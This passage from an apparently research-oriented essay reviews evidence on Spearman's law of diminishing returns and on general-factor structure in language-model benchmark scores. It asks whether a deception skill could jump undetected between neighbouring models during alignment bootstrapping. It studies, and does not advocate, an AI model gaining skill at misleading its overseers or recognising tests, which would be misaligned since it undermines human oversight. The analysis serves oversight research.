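Spearman thought of general ability as a kind of mental energy, and he explained his result by analogy with a steam engine, which does not go twice as fast when it gets twice as much coal. A child with little energy gains on every test from having more, but a child with plenty gains less, and that child's scores depend more on the particular abilities each test requires. Arden and Plomin (2007) point out in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* that Spearman was tentative about this explanation and offered little beyond the analogy.

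The psychologists Detterman and Daniel revived the idea in 1989 and gave it a clearer mechanism. In their account, all mental tasks rely on a few central processes, so a weakness in one process lowers performance on all of them. Detterman later remarked that, on Spearman's interpretation, g represents stupidity rather than intelligence. In a crude version of the account, a person's score on a test is the lower of two numbers, their central capacity and their specific skill. Two people might both have a specific skill of 6 in arithmetic and 9 in vocabulary. If the first has a central capacity of 4 and the second has 10, she scores 4 on both tests and he scores 6 and 9. Among people like her, the two scores rise and fall together because both depend on central capacity, while among people like him they depend on separate skills that may be largely unrelated.

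If returns diminish steadily, correlations should keep falling from average people to very able ones, whereas if the cause is a bottleneck, they should level off once the central processes are good enough. Detterman and Daniel's own data look more like a bottleneck. They used scores on a general-knowledge subtest to divide the norming samples of two standard IQ tests into five ability groups. Fogarty and Stankov (1995) quote the average correlations, before statistical correction, in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*. From the lowest group to the highest, they were 0.56, 0.37, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.26 on the adult test, and 0.42, 0.29, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.22 on the children's test. On both tests, nearly two thirds of the fall comes between the lowest group, with IQs below about 78, and the next one up, and there is no fall between the top two groups.

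The best-known evidence for the law mainly shows that people with very low scores tend to do badly at everything, which makes it harder to justify extending the law to minds more capable than most.

### Splitting a sample by ability

Most studies of differentiation compare a low-ability group with a high-ability group. Arden and Plomin did this with British twins, who took four tests at each of ages 7, 9 and 10. The sample ranged from 9,632 children at age 7 to 1,645 at age 10.

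The researchers first replaced each score with the value its rank would have on a bell curve, because lopsided distributions had been affecting the comparison. At each age, they then used the test with the highest loading to divide the children into a low half and a high half, and set that test aside. Dividing the children by total score would have artificially lowered the correlations, because among children with similar totals, one who does better on one test has to do worse on another.

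In each half, they calculated the first principal component of the remaining three tests. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as a single number can, and it serves as a stand-in for g. Its share of the variation shows how closely the tests hang together. For n tests that all correlate with each other at r, the share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With three tests, the share is therefore a third even if they are completely unrelated.

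Arden and Plomin split each pair of twins between two samples. In the first sample at age 7, the component accounted for 45.9% of the variation in the low half and 42.3% in the high half. By the formula, these shares imply average correlations of about 0.19 and 0.13. The low half had the larger share in both samples at all three ages, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, and mostly because of the girls. These six results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the two samples consist of each other's twins and the same children appear at several ages.

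The best-known study of this kind, by Ian Deary and colleagues in 1996, used eight tests taken by 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) reports its results. When the children were split by verbal reasoning score, the first component captured 43.6% of the variation in the other seven tests among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. The shares were 46.2% and 40.9% when they were split by numerical ability, and 52.9% and 46.2% when they were split by spatial ability. For the verbal split, these shares correspond to an average correlation between the seven tests of roughly 0.34 among low scorers and 0.26 among high scorers.

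Deary's team built low and high groups with similar distributions of scores, and Tucker-Drob puts the difference between them at only about two percentage points. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from how the groups were formed, since correlations are lower in a group whose scores vary less.

Other studies that handled the spread of scores more carefully, or fitted more complex models, found gaps of very different sizes. Tucker-Drob collects most of these results. The figures for the twins are averages across Arden and Plomin's two samples.

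| Sample | Extra share of variation captured by the general factor in the low-ability group |
| --- | --- |
| 3,430 university applicants | about 2 points |
| About 10,500 schoolchildren aged 14 to 17 | about 2 points |
| British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 | about 4, 2 and 3 points |
| 2,375 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18 | about 10 points |
| 823 Spanish adults aged 20 to 54 | about 12 points |
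| 6,359 people aged 2 to 95 | 23 points |

The comparison is rough because the tests and measures differ from row to row. Still, the small gaps come from fairly narrow samples, such as university applicants, which presumably include few people with very low scores. A bottleneck at the bottom of the range would produce this pattern.

Some large studies did not find that abilities are less correlated among the most able. Arden and Plomin mention one with two samples of more than 25,000 Danish draftees each. Tucker-Drob describes a careful analysis of twins aged 49 to 92 in which the loadings did not differ between ability groups.

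Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, pooled 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. They found that both the average correlation between tests and the average loading fall as ability rises, and that this tendency had barely changed over the century. But according to Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the pooled studies directly confirmed the hypothesis. Most of the studies also seem to have split their samples, so if splitting biases the results, pooling hundreds of them gives a precise but biased estimate.

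### Fitting a squared term

Tucker-Drob objected to splitting because ability has no natural dividing line, and because selecting people by their scores disturbs the very correlations that researchers want to compare. He kept everyone in one group and let the relation between general ability and each skill bend:

skill = L × g + q × g² + specific part

The slope of this curve, L + 2qg, is how much the skill rises for each extra unit of general ability. If q is zero, the slope is L for everyone. If q is negative, the slope gets smaller as g increases, which is the sign of differentiation. Researchers first fit the equation without the squared term, then add it and check whether the fit improves enough to justify it. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2017) use the same model in *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* and add that the effect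 should appear in several abilities before it counts as support for differentiation.

Tucker-Drob applied the method to a nationally representative sample of 6,273 people in the United States, aged 4 to 101. He found consistent support for ability differentiation and little sign that the effect changes with age.

*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) is the largest recent study to use a squared term. It analysed data from 17,979 American children tested seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules). Of the 34 squared-term coefficients, 26 were negative, six were not significantly different from zero, and two, both from the first round of testing, were positive. In reading, the last three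 rounds showed no significant effect.

Bardach and colleagues describe most of these coefficients as small, but their effects can be larger than that suggests. For mathematics in fifth grade, L was 0.84 and q was −0.12. If both are in units of one standard deviation of general ability, the slope is about 1.08 for a child one standard deviation below average and 0.60 for one the same distance above.

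In the same study, specific skills counted for less among more able children in 23 of 34 estimates. Under the bottleneck account they should count for more, because weak central processes prevent less able people from using their specific skills. In fifth-grade science, the effect of specific skill was about 0.56 for children one standard deviation below average in general ability and 0.24 for those one standard deviation above. Bardach and colleagues conclude that knowing a subject well can partly make up for low general ability.

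Tests with too few hard questions could also produce this pattern. Able children would all score near the top, so neither general ability nor specific skill could raise their scores much further, and both effects would shrink together, as they do here. In the maths and reading tests, each child got an easier or harder second part depending on how they did in the first, but the science test had the same 20 questions for every child. The researchers estimated ability with item response theory, which places questions and children on a common scale. This should reduce the problem, but it can't recover differences between children who all get nearly everything right.

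### Tests that are too easy for able people

Fogarty and Stankov think that unsuitable tests explain most of the law. They extend the mechanical metaphor to weight-lifting. Extra energy helps a weak person a lot with a moderately heavy weight, but hardly helps a strong person. With a very heavy weight, it helps only the strong person, because the weak person fails either way. Ordinary intelligence tests suit people of roughly average ability, so they distinguish poorly among the most able. When a test barely separates people, the differences between their scores are largely due to chance, and chance differences on one test don't correlate with those on another.

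This is the flat top of the S-shaped curve from the discussion of benchmark scores. A squared term with a negative coefficient describes a curve that flattens towards the top, and scores on an easy test flatten the same way even if the test-takers' minds all have the same structure.

To test their idea, Fogarty and Stankov selected 25 high-ability and 20 low-ability boys from 141 pupils at an Australian school. The boys took four tests one at a time, then two at once. In one pair, they looked for shapes hidden in a complex figure while listening for a changed note in a tune. The other pair combined two harder tasks, spotting a swapped letter in a sequence and working out how a set of tones had been reordered.

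The results were the opposite of Spearman's. Combined scores on the two pairs correlated at 0.44 among the high-ability boys and −0.02 among the low-ability boys. When the boys did the tests one at a time, the correlations were 0.34 and zero.

With 45 boys, this is weak evidence for a reversed law. The difference on the paired tasks just reached significance on a one-sided test, and a broader comparison of the correlations found no significant difference. The experiment does show that the choice of tests can matter a great deal. A second study supports this, using tests of perceptual speed, such as checking whether two numbers match. Everyone finds these tests easy, and people differ only in how fast they do them. The correlations were about the same among the 28 most able and the 29 least able of 179 adults.

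Both studies conflict with a law that is supposed to hold at every level of ability. But neither included many people with IQs below 80, so they don't rule out a bottleneck that matters mainly at the very bottom.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Murray, Dixon and Johnson, 2013) makes the statistical version of this criticism. It shows that skewed scores, which bunch up at one end of a scale, can easily create the appearance of the law, or its reverse, when no such effect exists. Sorjonen and Melin summarise the team's results on real tests. With split samples, support for the law rose and fell with the skew of the tests. With newer methods, the team looked for three signs of differentiation: a skewed distribution of g, loadings that change with g, and residuals that grow with g. Changing loadings appeared in sets of tests skewed one way and growing residuals in sets skewed the other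 way, but the predicted distribution of g never appeared.

Korneev and colleagues found that forcing the scores into a bell curve, as Arden and Plomin did, can create a false effect of its own, so it may not solve this problem. They simulated a population with no differentiation, removed the people with the highest general scores, and reshaped the remaining scores into a bell curve. They then fitted a model in which loadings and residuals can change with general ability. The pattern closely resembled the one from another simulation, in which they had built differentiation into the population. They doubt that this kind of analysis could tell the two cases apart, even in principle.

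How to interpret each study depends on who took part. The twins in Arden and Plomin's study were fairly representative of British children, so reshaping their scores probably did little harm. Korneev's team also analysed real data from 11,335 military recruits, a group that could easily lack people from one end of the range. In that data, the team could not separate genuine differentiation from the effects of selection and easy questions.

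### People who underperform on everything

Better tests would not remove a second source of error. Some people do badly because they are ill, don't care about the result or have trouble with the language of the instructions. These problems usually lower all of a person's scores together, so the low-scoring group includes people whose scores fell for reasons unrelated to the structure of their abilities.

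Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people, each with a true level of general ability and 15 test scores that depended on it to the same degree at every level. They then multiplied all of a person's scores by a number between 0 and 1, where a lower number represented a greater disturbance. Whenever they included a disturbance, whatever its distribution, the test scores correlated more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers.

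The newer methods did better but could still mislead. When most people scored close to their true ability and a few scored far below it, all three signs of differentiation appeared together in 81% of 1,000 simulations, compared with none when there was no disturbance. Sorjonen and Melin consider this kind of disturbance realistic in many testing situations, and it seems plausible in an ordinary classroom.

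They concede, however, that a lasting weakness in a central process would have the same mathematical effect as a temporary illness, because both lower all of a person's scores. If the cause is such a weakness, the "disturbance" is what Detterman and Daniel had in mind, and the differentiation is real. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could investigate by testing the same people on several days. If those who score low on the first day still score low a month later, illness and boredom become poor explanations, though weak language skills or a lasting lack of interest would remain possible.

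### How strong the case is now

The strongest reply to the critics is *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants that included only studies with sound methods. The results mostly supported ability differentiation in both children and adults, and the review concluded that the effects were large enough to matter in practice. It did not find that abilities become less correlated as children get older.

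In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), Breit, Brunner and colleagues then fitted curved relations to data from 4,129 people who had taken the German versions of the Wechsler intelligence tests. They found ability differentiation at every age, with the largest effects in young adults.

These results are hard to dismiss as a by-product of crude methods, and the failures of some newer studies count less against the law than they first appear to. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) showed that two of the three modern signs of the law tend not to appear together, for purely statistical reasons. When people with high average scores also have more even scores, estimated general ability tends to be skewed in the direction the law predicts,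 but the residuals tend to shrink with ability, whereas the law predicts that they grow. This pattern appeared in intelligence tests, reaction times and Olympic decathlon results. It was reversed in yearly incomes, where high earners had more uneven scores. Both signs appeared together in only about 1% of 2,469 subsamples of these data.

So whether or not a study finds all the signs, it can't settle whether differentiation is real. In most test data, correlations are probably somewhat lower among more able people. It is much less certain whether this reflects how their minds work, or whether correlations keep falling above average ability. A convincing test among the most able would need hard questions, plenty of very able people and repeated testing, and none of the studies described here combines all three.

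### From differences between people to change in one mind

If the law is true and machines behave similarly, the human figures suggest how much more likely skill jumps might become. In the earlier example, a skill with a loading of 0.9 had a 3% chance of gaining a full standard deviation in one small step, and general ability accounted for 81% of its variation. Lowering that share by two percentage points, like the smallest gaps in the table, raises the chance to 3.6%. Lowering it by 12 points raises the chance to about 7%, and lowering it by 23 points to about 10%.

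These figures assume that the skill's total variation stays the same, so that the residual grows by as much as the general part shrinks. But general ability might add less to the skill while the residual stays the same. If the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.6 in this way, the chance of the same jump would drop from 3% to about 2%, because the overall step would contribute less to it. A negative squared term shows that the slope falls, but not whether the residual grows.

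*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes the theory's prediction that residuals also grow, meaning that general ability leaves more variation unexplained among more able people. Any argument from Spearman's law that advanced AI will have sudden, isolated strengths relies on this prediction, which is the least secure part of the law. The evidence for it is poor. Sorjonen and Melin cite an analysis of 588 young Spanish adults in which the residuals tended to get smaller as general ability increased.

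Nearly all of this evidence also comes from comparing different people. The daily tests by Schmiedek and colleagues showed that such comparisons can be a poor guide to change within one person, so a person's abilities won't necessarily become more uneven as they improve.

Changes between generations are a closer parallel to successive AI models, since each new cohort grows up under different conditions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares representative Austrian samples from 2005 to 2018. Scores rose over the period and correlations between the subtests fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. A related study of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compares such changes to a decathlete becoming a specialist. The athlete may run better than ever, but their running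 is now a weaker predictor of how far they can throw. If that explanation is right, abilities become less correlated mainly because people concentrate on fewer of them, rather than because their general ability is greater.

Demetriou and colleagues draw on eight studies of people aged 4 to 85 to argue that skills separate in cycles as children develop. While children are acquiring an ability, such as drawing inferences from a rule, it becomes more closely tied to general ability. Once they have mastered it, it can vary more independently. On this view, general ability should predict an ability that is still new better than one that is well established.

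Bardach and colleagues followed the same children for about six years and found that the loadings on general ability neither rose nor fell consistently, but the part of each skill specific to its subject grew. In mathematics, the loading on this specific part was close to zero at the start of kindergarten, 0.18 by the end of first grade, 0.31 by the end of second and 0.39 by the end of third, and then it levelled off. Each subject had only one test, so some of this growth may reflect increasing familiarity with a kind of question. Taken at face value, the results fit a slow separation of skills across thousands of children, as years of lessons and differing interests would produce. We can't tell from these averages whether any one child's arithmetic improved gradually or jumped in a single month.

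## Benchmark scores across language models: how much one factor explains

The chance of a large jump in one skill depends heavily on the loadings, and the earlier calculation used invented ones. Developers and independent testers have run hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can estimate real loadings. They treat each model as a test-taker and measure how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. Most researchers find a general factor, often a stronger one than in people. They disagree about what causes it, and the cause affects how confidently we can infer from a small overall gain that no particular skill has jumped.

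### Finding a factor in a table of scores

Suppose five models take three benchmarks and get these invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Images | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

Coding correlates at 0.89 with both maths and images, and maths correlates at 0.60 with images. With the three benchmarks on the same scale, the first principal component (the kind of weighted sum that Arden and Plomin used as a stand-in for g) has weights of 0.55 for maths, 0.62 for coding and 0.55 for images. It captures 87% of the variation. All the weights are positive, so a model scores high on the component by doing well on all three benchmarks. The second principal component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining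 variation as possible. Here it is maths minus images, and it captures the other 13%.

Each model's average is exactly ten points above the previous model's, but its maths score is either 25 points higher or unchanged. Someone who saw only the 87% would probably miss this and call the models one-dimensional.

Factor analysis splits each score into a part shared with other tests and a part of its own, as in the equation behind the earlier calculation, and is meant to explain only the shared part. Principal component analysis doesn't separate the two parts, so its components also include some of what is specific to each test. If three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5, for example, the first principal component captures 67% of the variation in their scores, while a single factor accounts for 50% of that variation and 100% of the variation the benchmarks share. Published studies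 of language models use all three kinds of percentage, so a higher figure doesn't always mean a stronger factor.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, since even unrelated tests produce some components larger than others by chance. A common method, parallel analysis, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the components larger than those from the random tables.

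### From three factors to one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from 2020 to 2022, on 27 tasks. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors were positively correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could still underlie all three. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor.

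They also found that models given instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions and answer questions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). A correlation across 29 models can't show that the tuning caused either difference, but it suggests that a change in training can raise one ability while lowering another.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591. To address the objection that fine-tuned versions of one base model are not separate cases, they removed near-duplicates with a clustering method and then removed models with similar names and the same size. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar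 results. Some of the remaining models probably still share a base model, since such models can have quite different names.

The average correlation between the models' scores on 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac also expected four narrower abilities, as in human intelligence tests, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

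Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The selection was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and none covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor, although the correlations they found are also higher than those between the purely verbal parts of human intelligence tests.

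A more recent paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten harder and more varied benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores overall. Its share ranged from 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields (loading 0.77), to 89% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond (loading 0.94).

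The same researchers also gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, a set of abstract picture puzzles, had a correlation of just 0.09. The puzzles may measure an ability that the general factor misses. But with ten models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation might also be an ordinary positive one, with the low figure due to chance.

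Epoch AI calculates rank correlations instead of fitting a factor model. These measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small gap is good evidence for a general ability, since the gap should be much larger if maths and coding were separate abilities.

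Other studies find more factors, partly because of their methods. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They assumed the factors were uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general factor across several narrower ones. They also kept adding factors until these explained 85% of the variation. They do not claim eight is the only correct number.

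At the other extreme, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models, but it uses just five benchmarks, covering knowledge, science, maths and coding. In the paper's wider set of benchmarks, the programming test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro have a correlation of only 0.04, though some correlations in this wider set may be based on as few as five models.

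The largest sample is in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles.

| Study | Models | Tests | Typical correlation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, 82% of variation together |
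| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor with 66% of variation, plus one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of *shared* variation |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not stated | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not stated | One factor with 75% of variation |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 per pair of tests | 17 | 0.73 | No factor model |
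| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | not stated | First component with 90% of variation |

The correlations in the table are more consistent than the numbers of factors. We can be fairly confident that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, but the number of abilities found depends much more on the choice of tests and the rule for counting factors.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

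The studies so far need most of the models to have taken most of the tests. That is a problem for comparing models over many years, because old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones, so nobody bothers to run most of these combinations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. Their formula is the logistic curve from the earlier discussion of test scores, applied to whole benchmarks:

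score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's steepness.

The researchers estimated all three quantities from 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every steepness at one. A standard least-squares program then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The missing scores do little harm as long as the benchmarks overlap. If one group of models took an old benchmark and a newer one, and another group took the newer one and a very recent one, the shared benchmark links both groups on one scale.

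The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Its predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty increases by the same number, or if they all double while every steepness halves. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of zero and a steepness of one. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results per model and refits everything as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

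A single number per model predicts benchmark scores well. The predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also tested the method on scores left out of the fit and found a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

The exceptions may reflect the developers' priorities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images or other media.

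They also looked for signs that developers had trained specifically for well-known benchmarks, by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that the large companies report with estimates from those they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

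The index's formula assumes that capability is one-dimensional. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. The index therefore can't test whether capability is one-dimensional, but its success shows that one number usefully summarises these 38 benchmarks. None of the 38 measures how well a model deceives, detects deception or recognises that it is being tested.

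### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the best single number leaves unexplained. It applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half of the variation. Its largest weights are all positive and range only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles an average across benchmarks.

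The second component has positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The writer at first saw it as a mixture of skill at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and maths, until a colleague recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

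In a parallel analysis, this "Claudiness" was only borderline significant, and all the later components were about as small as those in random data. The method also filled many gaps in the table with estimates based on the five most similar cases. Such estimates can smooth away a model's peculiarities, which would make the remaining components look smaller than they are.

Even a perfect result of this kind would not rule out independent skills, because a component appears only when several benchmarks vary together. If 20 benchmarks each depended partly on a skill that no other benchmark measured, those 20 skills would form no component, and their effects would look like random noise. Half of the variation lies outside Epoch's first component, and an unknown part of that half could reflect real skills of this sort. If only one benchmark tested deception, a jump in that skill would be hard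 to see in such an analysis.

### One shared ability or many separate improvements

Epoch AI calls its two explanations of the general factor "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

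AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. By contrast, when language models first grew large, training them only to predict text from the web made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy investment in specialised training data and practice environments for particular industries. This isn't conclusive either, because training in one environment might still improve performance in others. A better test would be to give models an unusual task they weren't trained for and see whether their scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can rarely run such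 a test with confidence, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

The two explanations have different consequences for alignment bootstrapping. If there is one deep ability, it should also determine how well a model deceives and detects deception, so a large jump in either is unlikely when the overall gain is small. If developers are improving many abilities separately, the correlations among benchmarks reflect how developers divide their effort, and are weak evidence about abilities that no developer is deliberately improving. Those presumably include most of the skills that would help a model mislead its overseer. Such a skill might lag far behind the rest, or it might rise suddenly because a new training environment happened to reward it.

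Both explanations are probably partly right. Separate effort on each skill would not easily explain why benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks from the same category, unless every developer divided its effort in much the same way. But Claudiness can't be explained by a single deep ability alone. Benchmark correlations can't settle how far either explanation applies to a given skill.

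### Size, date, training data and the choice of tests

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly every task, so whatever the scores have in common is likely to reflect size. In a standard factor analysis of his data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When he removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

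These figures support a weaker claim than the one he makes. More than half of the variation in the factor is unrelated to the number of parameters, and a correlation of 0.48 among models of equal size is about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people. The number of parameters also leaves out how much data a model trained on, so a fuller measure of scale might explain more of the factor.

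Kearns then fitted a model in which size is a cause of the abilities and the scores follow a logistic curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He concludes that including size showed the general factor to be illusory. But he also fitted the logistic version without size, and the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve must have split up the factor. A general ability could still underlie the three factors, since his model allows them to correlate.

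If extra parameters improve every skill, larger models are more capable in general, so the general factor can be a proxy for size and still be real. But this is a problem for bootstrapping when model N+1 is the same size as model N and differs only in its training. We then can't use the part of the correlation due to size to predict that model N+1's skills will rise together.

Release date raises correlations in a similar way. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, but both improve from one year to the next. If differences between years contribute three times as much variance as differences within a year, the two skills will correlate at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, across the whole collection, which is about the same as Epoch's median. Epoch AI warns about this effect. Its results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5,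 released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank some models differently.

The samples are effectively smaller than they look because many of the models share origins. The leaderboard Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures, and many developers start from the same few base models or train on similar web text. If a base model is good at both maths and history, hundreds of its descendants may be too, but they are not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence that the two skills go together. Training data that contain benchmark questions can also raise several scores at once without making a model more able.

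The choice of tests can inflate the factor too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour maths and reasoning. Their method uses whole benchmarks, so arbitrarily splitting one in two would nearly double its influence. Ilić and Gignac dropped some questions because models that did well on the rest of the test did not do better on them. This is normal when designing a test of a single ability, but it removes some of the evidence for more than one.

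Even with a fixed set of benchmarks, the method of analysis can change the answer. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines economic benchmarks, which are meant to reflect paid work, using 421 model configurations. It finds that tests of these benchmarks' validity give different results depending on whether they are based on the structure of the scores or on prediction. So a benchmark that closely fits the general factor may still measure something distinct.

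### What the correlations leave open about neighbouring models

Alignment bootstrapping depends on the difference between two models that are close in capability and release date. Most of the differences that make the general factor strong, such as those in size and release date, are small between two such models.

We can use the loadings from Haznitrama and colleagues to estimate how likely one skill is to jump when the overall gain is small. With the overall step of 0.2 and residual correlation of 0.5 from the earlier calculation, a skill that loads at 0.94, like GPQA Diamond, has less than a 1% chance of gaining a full standard deviation in one step. A skill that loads at 0.77, like Humanity's Last Exam, has about a 9% chance. These figures are somewhat too high for real jumps in skill, because some of the gains would be measurement error. They could be far too low for a skill that depends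 less on general ability than any of these ten benchmarks do.

Correlations are weaker among models of similar general ability, an effect called range restriction. If general ability varied only a fifth as much as it does in the full sample, its correlation with GPQA Diamond scores would fall from 0.94 to about 0.49. Its correlation with Humanity's Last Exam scores would fall from 0.77 to about 0.23, so general ability would explain only about 5% of the differences in those scores.

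The Epoch index has the same limitation. In the original units, OpenAI's o3 has a capability of 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, that difference predicts a gain of at most 3.5 percentage points, but the index's prediction of a single score is typically off by about ten points. Two models from one developer will share some strengths and weaknesses, but if their errors correlate at 0.5, the typical error in the predicted difference between them is still about ten points. The index can therefore predict very reliably that GPT-5 will beat GPT-4 on almost every benchmark and still predict poorly how much GPT-5 gained over o3 on one benchmark.

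Maimon and colleagues compare two models with almost identical Elo scores on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), 1322 and 1316. The higher-rated model should win about 51% of their head-to-head contests, yet the two had substantially different profiles across the eight skills. Part of the reason may be that votes on short conversations are a crude measure of overall capability.

The size of the overall gain may be uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and calculated margins of error for the five highest-scoring models on each of three factors. The margins were too wide to rank the models decisively. One of the factors depended mostly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models resist common misconceptions, which suggests that truthfulness is partly separate from the other abilities in the data. A review cited in *One Capability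 or Many?* found that only 16% of benchmark papers reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

A developer who sees an unexpectedly high score on one deception test therefore can't tell from that score alone whether the skill has jumped or the test is noisy. Running several different deception tests would help, because a real jump, unlike random error, should show up in most of them.

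## Does the general factor weaken as AI systems become more capable?

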